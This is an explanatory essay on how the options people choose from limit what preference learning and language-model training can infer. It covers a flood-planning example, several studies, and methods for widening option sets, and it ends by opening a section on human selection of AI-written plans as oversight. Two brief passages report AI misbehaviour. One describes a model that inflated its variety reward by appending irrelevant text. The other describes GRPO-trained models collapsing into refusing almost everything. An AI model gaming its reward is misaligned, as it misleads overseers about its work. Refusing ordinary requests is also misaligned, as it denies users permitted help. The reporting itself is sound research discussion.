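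Suppose two groups of residents both value higher defences at 6, stricter rules at 5 and a residents' vote at 4. They disagree only about buy-outs, which the first group values at 10 and the second at 2. The table shows what each group would choose if $\beta$ is 1.

| Options shown | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Defences, rules | Defences 73%, rules 27% | Defences 73%, rules 27% |
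| Defences, rules, vote | Defences 67%, rules 24%, vote 9% | Defences 67%, rules 24%, vote 9% |
| Defences, rules, buy-outs | Buy-outs 98%, defences 2%, rules under 1% | Defences 72%, rules 27%, buy-outs 1% |

The value of buy-outs doesn't enter the formula in the first two rows, so the groups choose identically, and a learner can't detect this disagreement from those choices, however many there are. If the groups are the same size, someone who picks buy-outs from the third list is about 74 times as likely to come from the first group as from the second, so even one such choice is strong evidence.

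A reward model trained without buy-outs will still score them, because it can score any text. It might extrapolate from how people judged relocation advice, for example. But it would predict the same score for both groups and be wrong about at least one of them.

Rare positions cause a milder version of the same problem. If annotators compare two independent draws from the flood model, 18 percent of the comparisons are between a buy-out and some other position. The figure is 8 percent for a residents' vote and 2 percent for taking no action. Fewer than one in a thousand comparisons is between a vote and taking no action.

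Near-copies can also mislead a learner. Suppose someone who values walls and buy-outs equally sees three similar walls and one buy-out. The formula predicts they will pick the buy-out a quarter of the time. But a person who first decides between a wall and a buy-out would pick the buy-out half the time, and the learner would wrongly infer that they value buy-outs more. Freedman and colleagues point to newer choice models that allow for people's indifference between similar options.

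### When the learner is wrong about the options

In the cases so far, the learner had a correct record of which options people saw. Freedman and colleagues studied what happens when the learner assumes the wrong set of options, a problem they call *choice set misspecification*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

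In the flood example, suppose a council can choose only between higher defences and stricter rules, and picks defences. This choice gives no evidence of its view of buy-outs. But a learner that wrongly counts buy-outs among the options, starting from even odds, would calculate that the council is about 40 times as likely to share the second group's values as the first's.

Freedman and colleagues sort such errors by two features. The letter shows whether the best option was available to the person (A) or was only in the set the learner assumed (B). The number shows whether the assumed set is smaller than the real one (1), larger (2) or partly different (3). Class B1 can't occur, because a set that lies entirely within the real one can't contain an option the person lacked. The table applies the classes to a council that values buy-outs most, then defences, then rules. The last column comes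 from the researchers' own experiments.

| Class | Options the council had | Options the learner assumes | Council picks | Average harm in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Defences, rules, buy-outs | Defences, buy-outs | Buy-outs | 0.04 |
| A2 | Defences, buy-outs | Defences, rules, buy-outs | Buy-outs | −0.04 |
| A3 | Defences, buy-outs | Rules, buy-outs | Buy-outs | 0.00 |
| B2 | Defences, rules | Defences, rules, buy-outs | Defences | 0.23 |
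| B3 | Defences, rules | Defences, buy-outs | Defences | 2.06 |

The experiments used four simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set. A robot used that route to infer what the person cared about, then planned its own route. The harm is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

The error in class A2 helped slightly on average. The person had picked the best route, so when the robot assumed that they had also rejected some other routes, the judgements it attributed to them were ones they would have made. Classes A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected harm is zero when the two sets are equally likely to be swapped and the person would pick the same option from either.

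Class B3 did by far the most damage because the person's choice can be the worst option in the set that the robot assumes. In one case, the person took a long route through lava because the only alternative was slightly worse. The robot compared that route with shorter and safer ones that the person never had, and inferred that the person preferred long routes and lava.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Each class had only 24 cases, and a single case accounts for half of the total harm in B3. The median harm was zero in every class. Freedman and colleagues drew most of the option sets at random, a method they call unrealistic. In a separate test with a more natural bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and this small difference made the robot plan badly.

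Developers who collect comparisons normally know which answers they showed, so they can avoid most of these errors. The risk is greater when a model learns from decisions without the lists people chose from. Council minutes might record that a city chose a flood wall but not that an AI system had offered it three walls. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large set of options, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. That advice suits cases where people had the best option available. When a narrow list left that option out, assuming a larger set leads to B2, so storing the list with the choice is safer.

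### The Community Alignment study

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how much narrow sets matter for real language models. They first surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a blog headline or ideas for overcoming stage fright, and picked their favourite of four answers to each.

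One of the four answers was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers prompted the same model to write the other three with varied values, and selected them by hand. Two of these stood at opposite ends of a known difference in values, and the third was balanced.

Most of the requests concerned two differences that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in worldwide surveys. *Traditional* values emphasise religion, family and authority, while *secular-rational* values put reason and individual choice first. *Survival* values emphasise economic and physical security, while *self-expression* values emphasise autonomy, tolerance and participation in decisions. An earlier exploratory study, in which about 200 people per country could write their own preferred answers, had suggested that these differences were especially relevant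 to chatbots.

The researchers scored each choice as 0 for traditional or survival, 0.5 for balanced and 1 for secular-rational or self-expression, and averaged each person's scores. These averages varied considerably within every country but were similar across countries. Then 21 models answered the same requests 20 times each, and GPT-4o judged which way, if any, each answer leaned relative to the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' averages were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41 percent of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

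The 41 percent figure is less reliable than it appears because the main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which people picked 61 percent of the time in the United States and 35 percent in India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four answers. But the excluded choices also show that many people were content with the model's default answer.

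The exclusion leaves little data per person. If the requests were evenly split between the two differences, a typical American's score on each is based on about three choices. People who picked at random among the three written answers would score at or above the midpoint on both scales about 40 percent of the time. The models' lowest scores seem to be near the midpoint, so random picking could produce a figure close to 41 percent. Some of the variety among people is therefore noise. Noise affects the models' averages much less because those averages cover all the requests.

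### What sets of four contained

The study's results on coverage don't depend on those individual scores. Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew sets of four independent answers from each model at a temperature of 1, and checked whether each set had at least one answer that expressed a given value. On average, 15 percent of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30 percent a survival-oriented one. Changing the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values.

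They then asked a model for all four answers at once, instructing it to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". This is a simple form of *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one answer makes similar ones less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent, and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53 percent, although the instruction named neither value.

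The residents' vote in the flood example also has an inclusion rate of 15 percent, and it would take about 22 independent draws to raise that to 60 percent. So the one-line instruction raised the inclusion rate about as much as 18 extra answers would have, without giving anyone more to read. Four sets in ten still had no traditional answer.

### The effect on training

To see what a model could learn from each kind of set, the researchers took requests from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values, and prepared three versions of the data. In the first, a single Llama model wrote the four answers independently. The second used PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. In the third, the same Llama model wrote four diverse answers together.

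An automated judge then simulated an annotator with one fixed value, for instance by always picking the most traditional answer in a set. When the answers tied, it picked one at random. If all four answers to a question are secular, the choice therefore carries almost no information about the annotator's values.

The researchers used four methods to adapt Llama models to these choices:

- *Prompting* puts ten examples of preferred answers in the model's instructions.
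- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate the preferred answers.
- *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.
- *Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, has the model write several answers and reinforces those that the judge scores above the group's average.

The researchers applied DPO and GRPO after supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often the judge found the adapted 70-billion-parameter model more traditional than the original. A rate of 50 percent means no change.

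| Method | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 51% | 52% | 59% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 54% | 71% |
| DPO | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| GRPO | 62% | 59% | 79% |

With independent answers, DPO had no measurable effect, even though the annotator always preferred the most traditional answer. Using 21 models instead of one helped only slightly. For survival values, diverse answers raised the DPO result from 58 to 85 percent. Diverse answers also helped the model learn values it already favoured, but the gains for secular-rational values were smaller, with win rates between 55 and 70 percent after fine-tuning.

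The improvement did not hold for every method and value, although Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe it that way. When they used prompting to steer the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model towards survival values, the win rate was 43 percent with diverse answers and 49 percent with answers from 21 models. With GRPO, models trained on independent answers tended to collapse into refusals, in some cases replying "no" to almost everything, so the researchers often kept them closer to the original model. That restraint may account for part of the difference in the GRPO results.

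The other fine-tuning results are strong evidence that the option sets had limited what the models learned. The models learned much more when the answers on offer changed but the requests and the judge stayed the same. The percentages don't measure the share of people who would be happier, since no human annotators took part in this experiment.

### A dataset of wider choices

The researchers then collected people's choices in a dataset called Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Each annotator saw four answers at a time. In the first turn of a conversation, three were diverse answers that the model had written together, and the fourth was its default answer. In later turns, all four were diverse. The researchers instructed annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value.

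About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44 percent come with a written reason. These reasons could help with the identification problem in the flood example. An annotator who picks higher defences might write "I'd rather they helped us move", a preference that can't be inferred from the choice alone. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also see how people divide over the same options.

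The annotators were less varied than the researchers had intended. All of them had to know some English, and the group was highly educated. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers published subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but warned against treating these as fully representative.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) later trained a Llama model on Community Alignment's choices and compared its answers with national value profiles from a survey of middle managers. Training moderately improved the match for India but did not improve it for Brazil. This is only weak evidence against the dataset, because the 15,000-person survey had found that people's choices on everyday requests varied much more within countries than between them.

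Agarwal and colleagues also built their own dataset from a values survey. They used a language model to turn each respondent's views into a scenario with two contrasting answers, one of which matched the respondent's position, so every comparison reflected a real difference in values. Models trained on this dataset moved closer to the national profiles of all five countries tested. But the models kept only about 18 percent of the variation between countries when trained with DPO, and about 30 percent when trained with supervised fine-tuning. Wider option sets can therefore add a disagreement to the data, but training may not preserve it.

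### How far the findings extend

Zhang, Milli and colleagues regard their negative result as the stronger one, because if models can't learn two of the best-known differences in values from independent answers, they are unlikely to learn subtler ones. The success with diverse answers covers only those two differences. Telling a model to vary the values in its answers may also help less with a list of flood plans, which might be missing an engineering idea that has little to do with anyone's values.

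The automated judge correctly labelled 80 to 91 percent of the hand-labelled survey answers, depending on the language and the value. Errors of this size could shift the coverage figures, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 15 to 60 percent unless the judge systematically misread one kind of set. In the training experiments, the same judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results. A model could therefore learn what the judge labels traditional without learning traditional values, but this would still show that the option sets determine what a model can learn.

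Whether a model should learn every preference is a separate question. Agarwal and colleagues found that their training barely changed models' answers on gender equality. They suggest that matching some countries' views more closely would mean endorsing unequal rights to work, which conflicts with models' existing safety training. Their dataset still includes such views as respondents expressed them, and they leave others to decide what to do with them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also don't recommend steering models towards every preference.

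Learning about a preference doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. The council can learn that some residents want only homeowners to vote on the flood plan, and still refuse. When an option never appears in the data, nobody openly decides whether to reject it, and views that deserve a hearing are lost along with those that deserve rejection.

### When choices shape the next lists

Typicality bias makes annotators favour familiar answers among those they see. If people choose from a narrow set of options and the next generator learns from their choices, its options could be narrower still. Part of this feedback loop already exists for images. JourneyDB, a public training dataset, consists of pictures that Midjourney users chose to enlarge, according to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024).

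Ferbach and colleagues analysed what happens if a model retrains only on chosen outputs, round after round. When people choose from very long lists according to the standard choice model, the probability of output $x$ changes from $p_t(x)$ to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) \cdot \frac{e^{v(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{v} \text{ over the model's outputs}}$$

Each round of training shifts probability toward the outputs people like more, until only the best-liked remain. But a round can only multiply existing probabilities, so a position that starts at zero stays at zero.

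Suppose the overseer always picks a buy-out when at least one of four independent draws offers one. The probability of a buy-out per draw rises from 0.10 to 0.34 after one round of retraining, 0.81 after two and 0.999 after three. The overseer gets what they wanted, but anyone who prefers another plan now sees almost only buy-outs. If a sampling cut-off had blocked buy-outs from the start, the same process would have moved the model towards higher defences, and the selection loss of 4 points would have become permanent.

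The outcome changes when people disagree. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) analysed a loop in which two groups with different preferences take turns at random. If 30 percent of choices come from people who want buy-outs and 70 percent from people who want defences, the model can settle near a 30/70 mixture of the two. This requires that both favourites have some probability at the start and that each group gets little value from the other's favourite. Under the theorem's assumptions, all other positions still disappear, so the model could lose a residents' vote even if both groups rank it second.

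Adding new data from outside the loop also helps. In one of Ferbach and colleagues' experiments, an image model was retrained on pictures that a classifier could easily recognise. The researchers didn't design this rule to favour any type of object, yet the mix of planes, animals and vehicles became increasingly uneven. When they mixed real photographs into each round, the proportions stayed roughly equal. For flood plans, the equivalent would be to keep adding proposals that residents and engineers wrote without the model.

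Experiments with language models give the loop only partial support. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as superstitious optimism and then trained them repeatedly on their own outputs. With DPO, the trait reliably grew stronger when each round continued from the previous model, but mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original. With training on model-written documents, it grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

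The DPO experiments assumed that users always prefer the newest model's answers to the original's, which builds in much of the pressure to amplify a trait. They also measured the strength of the trait, which can increase without a loss of variety, and the models' outputs at first became less predictable as the trait grew stronger. The results suggest that a developer who keeps updating one model on users' choices runs a greater risk than one who starts afresh each time, but they don't show that lists of options become narrower.

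People's preferences may change as well. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose tastes drift towards whatever the generator produces, and finds that the long-run result depends on whether reference data stays in the training mix. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 838,000 conversations between real users and OpenAI's models on a site that gave access to them, and measured the variety of ideas in what users wrote, especially about morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. It also turned downward after each of three model updates, though some of the results depended on how the researchers measured variety.

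Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and don't know what caused the drops. The evidence covers only three dates, and something else may have changed on the site at the same time. The data also concern what users wrote, whereas the feedback loop depends on what they choose. None of these studies tracks a publicly used generator to see whether people's choices from a narrow list lead it to offer a narrower one. Companies with their own chatbots could do this by giving randomly chosen users wider option sets and training a separate model on each group's choices.

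## Ways to generate a wider option set

If a council's AI-generated lists of options never include a residents' vote, the council can change a model setting, reword its request, ask several models, or pick its list from a much larger pool of drafts. Developers can also retrain the model. Most of these methods don't require anyone to know what is missing, which makes them widely useful but also means they can add variety and still leave out the vote.

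### Higher temperature

In the flood example, four independent draws have a 15 percent chance of including a residents' vote at temperature 1, and more than a one-in-three chance at temperature 2. Real systems rarely gain this much, because they apply the temperature to each token, and at high settings the model starts to pick words that don't fit. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in a test where models wrote database queries. At high temperatures, many queries were too malformed to run, so the extra variety stopped producing more correct ones.

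Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, found that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect on how far apart models' opinions were on average. Yao asked seven models 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations, on subjects such as religion, gender and economic systems, and used another model to extract the separate opinions from the answers. Yang and colleagues found a large gain in coverage between 0.3 and 1.0, so a council should avoid very low temperatures, but it can't expect much from going above the usual ones.

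### Asking for a list

A model that writes several options in one response can take account of what it has already written. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit by having 18 open-weight models each give 50 answers per request, using requests from real conversations. The score is the total quality of the distinct answers as a percentage of the most that 50 answers could earn. The best model scored 18.5 percent when it wrote one answer at a time, 19.7 percent when it wrote two and 23.8 percent when it listed as many as it could. A model picked at random gained more, rising from 9.9 to 18.1 percent.

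However, individual answers were better when the model wrote them one at a time. In the long lists, quality fell and became less predictable further down. A council that asks for twenty plans will probably get some weak ones near the end, though the unusual ideas may be there too.

The gain was larger in the Community Alignment study, where asking for four diverse answers quadrupled the share of sets that included a traditional answer. Yao tried a similar instruction to consider diverse perspectives and found almost no effect, probably because Yao still collected each answer in a separate conversation, so the model could not deliberately make the answers differ. Asking for diversity seems to help mainly when the model writes the whole set.

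Asking again in the same conversation also widens the range of opinions. In another of Yao's conditions, the model answered and then received a neutral follow-up such as "What other thoughts do you have on this topic?" For every model, three rounds of this produced opinions that were further apart than those from single answers.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, in which the user requests a list of answers with a probability for each. Their ready-made prompt instructs the model to sample five responses at random from the full distribution and give the probability of each.

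The reasoning builds on typicality bias. If training has pushed a model towards typical answers, it will give a typical response to any request. When someone asks for one joke about coffee, that response is a well-worn joke. But a typical response to a request for jokes with their probabilities has to contain several jokes, ideally in roughly the proportions found in the text the model first learned from. In one check, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the 50 US states, averaged over ten trials, came close to the states' frequencies in a large training corpus.

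The method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as separate requests on poems, stories and jokes, according to a similarity measure. Human raters also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Separate requests | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

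For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. For stories, the list alone did almost nothing, and the gain came from also asking for probabilities. Either pattern could hold for flood plans.

Zhang and colleagues also tested coverage directly, using 40 questions that each had at least 20 correct answers, such as naming a US state. Over 100 answers per question, verbalized sampling found more of the correct answers than separate requests or plain lists did, and almost all its answers were correct. These questions are easier than planning problems because the full list of answers could be looked up in an encyclopaedia.

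A user can also ask only for answers whose probability is below some threshold, and lower thresholds produced more varied texts. In the flood example, only the residents' vote and "take no action" have probabilities below 0.10, so this request would target the positions that ordinary lists omit. But the prompt asks for the probability of each response, and a model could accurately assign 0.05 to each of five differently worded proposals for a flood wall. Asking for the probability of each approach, regardless of wording, should reduce the risk of such repetition.

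Verbalized sampling recovers part of the variety that post-training removes. On the poem task, a 70-billion-parameter base model had a variety score of 45 percent. After preference training, the model scored 11 percent with separate requests and about 30 percent with verbalized sampling. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from the method as smaller ones and lost less quality. Asking for too many answers in one request still lowered quality, so Zhang and colleagues usually asked for five at a time and repeated the request.

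### Personas

With *persona prompting*, the user asks the same question many times and tells the model to answer as a different person each time. Yao described the same 20 people at four levels of detail. The shortest description was one sentence about an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher." The longest included details such as age, race, income, religion and politics, plus a life story of about 150 words.

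On most models, the one-sentence description produced most of the increase in the spread of opinions. It spread opinions about 2.5 times as much as the best of four simpler methods, which was to assign the model a personality such as "analytical and cautious". Adding name, age, race, gender and location didn't reliably help, and on three of the seven models it brought opinions closer together. Adding life stories restored some of the spread. Going from no persona to the fullest one raised the average distance between opinions by 13.6 percent when each persona gave a single answer.

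Models with the fullest personas produced about 40 percent fewer opinions, but in samples of equal size, their opinions covered 13 to 61 percent more categories. A council that takes ten options from each method should therefore see more kinds of plan with personas, but one that reads every answer may gain less.

Adding personas helped more than using longer descriptions. When Yao divided the 20 people into four groups, 59 to 82 percent of one group's categories had no close match in another group. Chance explains part of this difference, since random halves of the answers generated without personas also differed by about 30 percent.

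Yao suspects that demographic details lead models to produce stereotypes. This is a serious problem for a council because the tenants' wish to move rarely appears in print, so a model playing a tenant may ask for a higher wall instead. The test with book reviews showed that roles also don't guarantee new combinations of ideas. The council would do better to choose roles with different stakes in the flood, such as insurer, shopkeeper and ecologist, and to include real tenants' remarks in the prompt.

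### Several models and several conversations

Liu and colleagues found that different models did best on different requests. The best model overall scored 23.8 percent on requests from real conversations, and splitting the 50 answers between the two best models raised this to 25.6 percent. On a second, hand-selected set of questions, splitting lowered the score from 47.0 to 45.6 percent. Using the best of the 18 models for each question would have scored 33.0 percent on the first set and 59.6 percent on the second.

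Nobody knows in advance which model is best for a request, and a model picked after scoring every answer may have won partly by luck. Liu and colleagues trained a *router*, a small program that reads a request and predicts which model will do best. It reached 26.3 percent on new requests from the first set but did not clearly beat the best single model on the second set.

The best single model on the first set was one of the smallest, with a billion parameters. It rarely repeated itself, but its answers were worse than those from models matched to each request. A council can't assume that the most capable model produces the widest range of plans, or that a model with a wide range produces good ones.

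Pooling looked better in the newspaper debates, but the five models there wrote five times as many essays as one model, whereas Liu and colleagues kept the total number of answers fixed. Pooling is most useful when someone can sort through the extra material.

Changing the form of the conversation also adds opinions. Yao compared interviews, in which each persona answered alone three times, with discussions among five personas. On average, 79 percent of the categories from one format had no close match in the other, compared with roughly 30 percent expected by chance. But opinions converged in the discussions. Personas raised the number of categories by 82 percent in interviews and by only 15 percent in discussions, and telling the participants to disagree did not make their opinions more varied. A council that uses several AI agents should collect each agent's proposals before the agents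 see one another's.

### Choosing a short list from a large pool

Software can easily generate 200 drafts and choose a few, so the council doesn't have to read them all. An option's low probability in a single draw matters much less in a pool that large. For example, 200 independent draws from the flood model would include a residents' vote more than 99.9 percent of the time and "take no action" 87 percent of the time.

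If the council knows what people want, the choice from the pool should depend on it. Suppose three equally large groups of residents value four options as follows.

| Group | Defences | Rules | Buy-outs | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

If the list has room for two options, each group's selection loss is 10 minus the value of its preferred option on the list.

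| Options shown | First group's loss | Second group's loss | Third group's loss | Worst loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences, rules | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3.7 |
| Defences, buy-outs | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Defences, vote | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Rules, buy-outs | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Rules, vote | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Buy-outs, vote | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |

Pairing stricter rules with a vote keeps the largest loss for any group as small as possible, at 5 points. Pairing either defences or buy-outs with a vote gives the smallest average loss, 2 points, but one group loses 6. The council has to decide whether it cares more about the average resident or the worst-served group. If the list has three places, it can show defences, buy-outs and a vote, which include every group's favourite. Stricter rules are no group's first choice, so they are useful here only as a compromise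 when the list is too short to include every favourite.

Database researchers study a similar problem under the name *regret-minimizing sets*. They look for a few items such that any user, whatever their tastes within some broad class, loses little by seeing only those items. *Proportional committee selection*, from voting theory, uses group size to decide which groups should be represented. It commonly requires that, with $k$ places, a group with at least $1/k$ of the voters and a shared favourite get at least one option it supports. Each of the three groups is large enough to claim a place when there are three places, but not when there are two.

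Both approaches require knowing what people value. A survey of residents is a safer source for this than a language model, which may overlook the same values as the generator.

### Determinants

When nobody knows the values, a program can favour options that are good and unlike one another. A *determinantal point process* does this by assigning a probability to every possible set. The idea comes from quantum physics, and researchers have since used it for recommendations and summaries. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, illustrate it with two items. If the options have qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$, which is 1 for identical options and 0 for unrelated ones, the determinant is

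$$\det\begin{pmatrix} q_1 & s\sqrt{q_1 q_2} \\ s\sqrt{q_1 q_2} & q_2 \end{pmatrix} = q_1 q_2\,(1 - s^2)$$

The chance of choosing the pair is proportional to this number. Two flood walls, each with quality 6 and a similarity of 0.95, score 36 × 0.0975, or about 3.5. A wall with quality 6 and a buy-out with quality 4, with a similarity of 0.3, score 24 × 0.91, or about 21.8. The second pair is about six times as likely to be chosen, although the buy-out has lower quality. For larger sets, the determinant is zero if any two options are identical.

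This protects against a flaw in simpler scores, which can rate a list with duplicates above a list of different plans. If a wall and a buy-out are at distance 1, a list with two copies of each has an average distance of 0.67 between its items, which is higher than the average for four different plans that are all 0.6 apart. Chen and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model to recommend cities. With a reward for quality alone, the model kept naming the same city. When they added average distance to the reward, two cities dominated. With the determinant, it named the widest range.

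*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* applies the idea to finished answers, without retraining the model. The method, PoolDPP, generates a pool of a few hundred texts, turns each into a vector that represents its meaning, and scores its quality by the probability the model assigns to it. It then either draws a small set at random according to the determinants or builds a set step by step to make the determinant large.

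One test of PoolDPP used database questions with more than one valid reading. For example, "employees with managers in the NYC office" can mean that the managers work there or that the employees do. PoolDPP chose three queries from each pool of 200, and over most of the range it found more valid readings at a given accuracy than ordinary sampling. But it can only choose from queries the model has written, and the pools contained at most 42 percent of the valid readings on average. The chosen sets kept only about half of those.

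The similarity measure also determines which options count as different. Suppose one text describes a flood wall in a legal memo and another describes the same wall in a cheerful letter to residents. If the software scores their similarity as 0.2 because the styles differ, the pair gets 36 × 0.96, or about 34.6, which is higher than the score for the wall and the buy-out. The council should test the measure on a few pairs whose similarity it already knows before using it on the whole pool.

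### Training for variety or coverage

Developers can train the model itself to give more varied answers. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a pool of answers, and training then favours good but rare ones over poor but common ones. This increased the variety of its stories by 74.6 percent while their quality stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues add the logarithm of the determinant to the reward for each group of answers. The trained model found at least one correct answer in ten tries on 91.2 percent of a set of school-level maths problems, compared with 87.9 percent after ordinary training. Its success rate on a single try was nearly unchanged.

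*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) rewards models for covering a reference set of viewpoints, whereas neither earlier method specifies which positions to include. The data pairs each everyday situation with at least five viewpoints. Small models first learn to write a list of viewpoints followed by a summary. They then write several answers for each situation, and a program matches the viewpoints in each answer to the reference ones. Each answer gets up to 1.5 points for coverage, up to 0.3 for avoiding repetition and up to 0.2 for format, and training reinforces the answers that score above the average for their group.

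Each viewpoint can match only one reference viewpoint, so that a vague sentence about fairness can't get credit for several. In one comparison, training without this rule lowered the final score from 54.6 to 39.4.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 47.2 for how well its answers matched the reference viewpoints. The untrained version scored 27.3 when the prompt asked for several viewpoints, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, which used new questions and an automated judge, the trained model scored 0.428, compared with 0.337 for the untrained version and 0.441 for GPT-5.4.

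Language models also wrote the reference viewpoints, which people then reviewed. Reviewers can reject a bad viewpoint more easily than they can notice a missing one. A model trained on these viewpoints learns to cover views that another model generated. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour majority groups.

### More variety without the missing position

A diversity score can rise because the list now includes a residents' vote, because a floating neighbourhood has replaced one of two similar walls, or because the walls are now described in different prose styles. A higher score therefore doesn't show whether the list includes the vote.

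Fu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with different weights on coverage and on *uniqueness*, the share of viewpoints in an answer that don't repeat one another. The table gives the results for situations with five reference viewpoints.

| Weight on coverage : uniqueness | Match with reference viewpoints | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 53.9 | 91.4 |
| 5 : 1 | 54.6 | 97.7 |
| 3 : 1 | 48.8 | 98.5 |
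| 1 : 1 | 43.7 | 99.0 |

Discouraging repetition a little helped, and it also stopped the model from lengthening its answers to pick up extra matches. Discouraging it more made the viewpoints slightly more distinct, but they matched the reference set much less well. A tester who compared the models only on distinctness would have chosen the one with the worst coverage.

Maths problems also show that more varied options are not always more useful. When PoolDPP chose ten solutions mainly for their differences, they were far more varied than ten ordinary samples, but the share of problems with at least one correct solution went from 92.5 to 91.5 percent, and the share of individual solutions that were correct fell from 68 to 50 percent. Similarly, in the reanalysis of the time metaphors, rewording the prompts made the texts less alike but did not clearly add ideas.

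A model can learn to inflate its variety score. In an early version of their maths experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded correct final answers and variety. The model learned to solve the problem first and then add irrelevant text, which made its answers look different from one another. Yao warns that measures of spread could likewise reward opinions that are implausible or off topic.

Counting only valid answers removes some of this false variety. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) does this and finds more variety in meaning after post-training than before, because the base models gave so many invalid answers. Among valid answers, models trained on preferences generally repeated themselves more than models trained only on examples. Both results matter to a council, which needs plans that can work and that aren't all flood walls.

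To find out whether a new method has added the vote as an option, the council has to compare how often the old and new methods include it, regardless of the diversity score.

### The burden of long lists

Adding options can't increase the selection loss, but it can make choosing harder, an effect called *choice overload*. In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting stand with either 6 or 24 jams in a grocery shop. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3 percent of those who stopped there bought jam, compared with 30 percent at the smaller one.

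Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. A 2015 analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that large selections cause more trouble when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, and people are unsure what they want.

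Flood plans fit that description better than jam does. But a council has staff, several meetings and a duty to decide, so it is less likely to give up without choosing. Twelve plans are also easier to choose from if they fall under four approaches than if they are unrelated, because councillors can compare the approaches first and then read the details of one or two.

The example with three groups shows one way to decide when to stop adding options. Adding a third option to the list cuts the average loss from 2 to 0, which is probably worth an extra page of reading. Adding a fourth, for stricter rules, cuts it no further. Real values are uncertain, so the council might keep a few more options in an appendix and let any member bring them into the debate, though this works only if members read the appendix.

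## Selection as oversight of plans and decisions

Some researchers want to control very capable AI systems by having AI write plans and people choose among them, as the council does with its language model. Armed forces are testing the same arrangement for combat. In both settings, the human choice is meant to keep people safe as well as to get them a good plan.

Those aims depend on coverage to different degrees. An overseer can refuse a harmful plan no matter how narrow the list is, as long as the consequences of refusing are bearable. But to steer events towards a particular goal, the overseer needs a list that includes a plan for reaching it.

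### The open agency model

Eric Drexler proposes dividing planning and action among many AI systems, an arrangement he calls an *open agency*. People who worry about advanced AI often picture a single agent that forms plans internally and then carries them out. The idea follows his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which also questioned modelling advanced AI as one rational agent.

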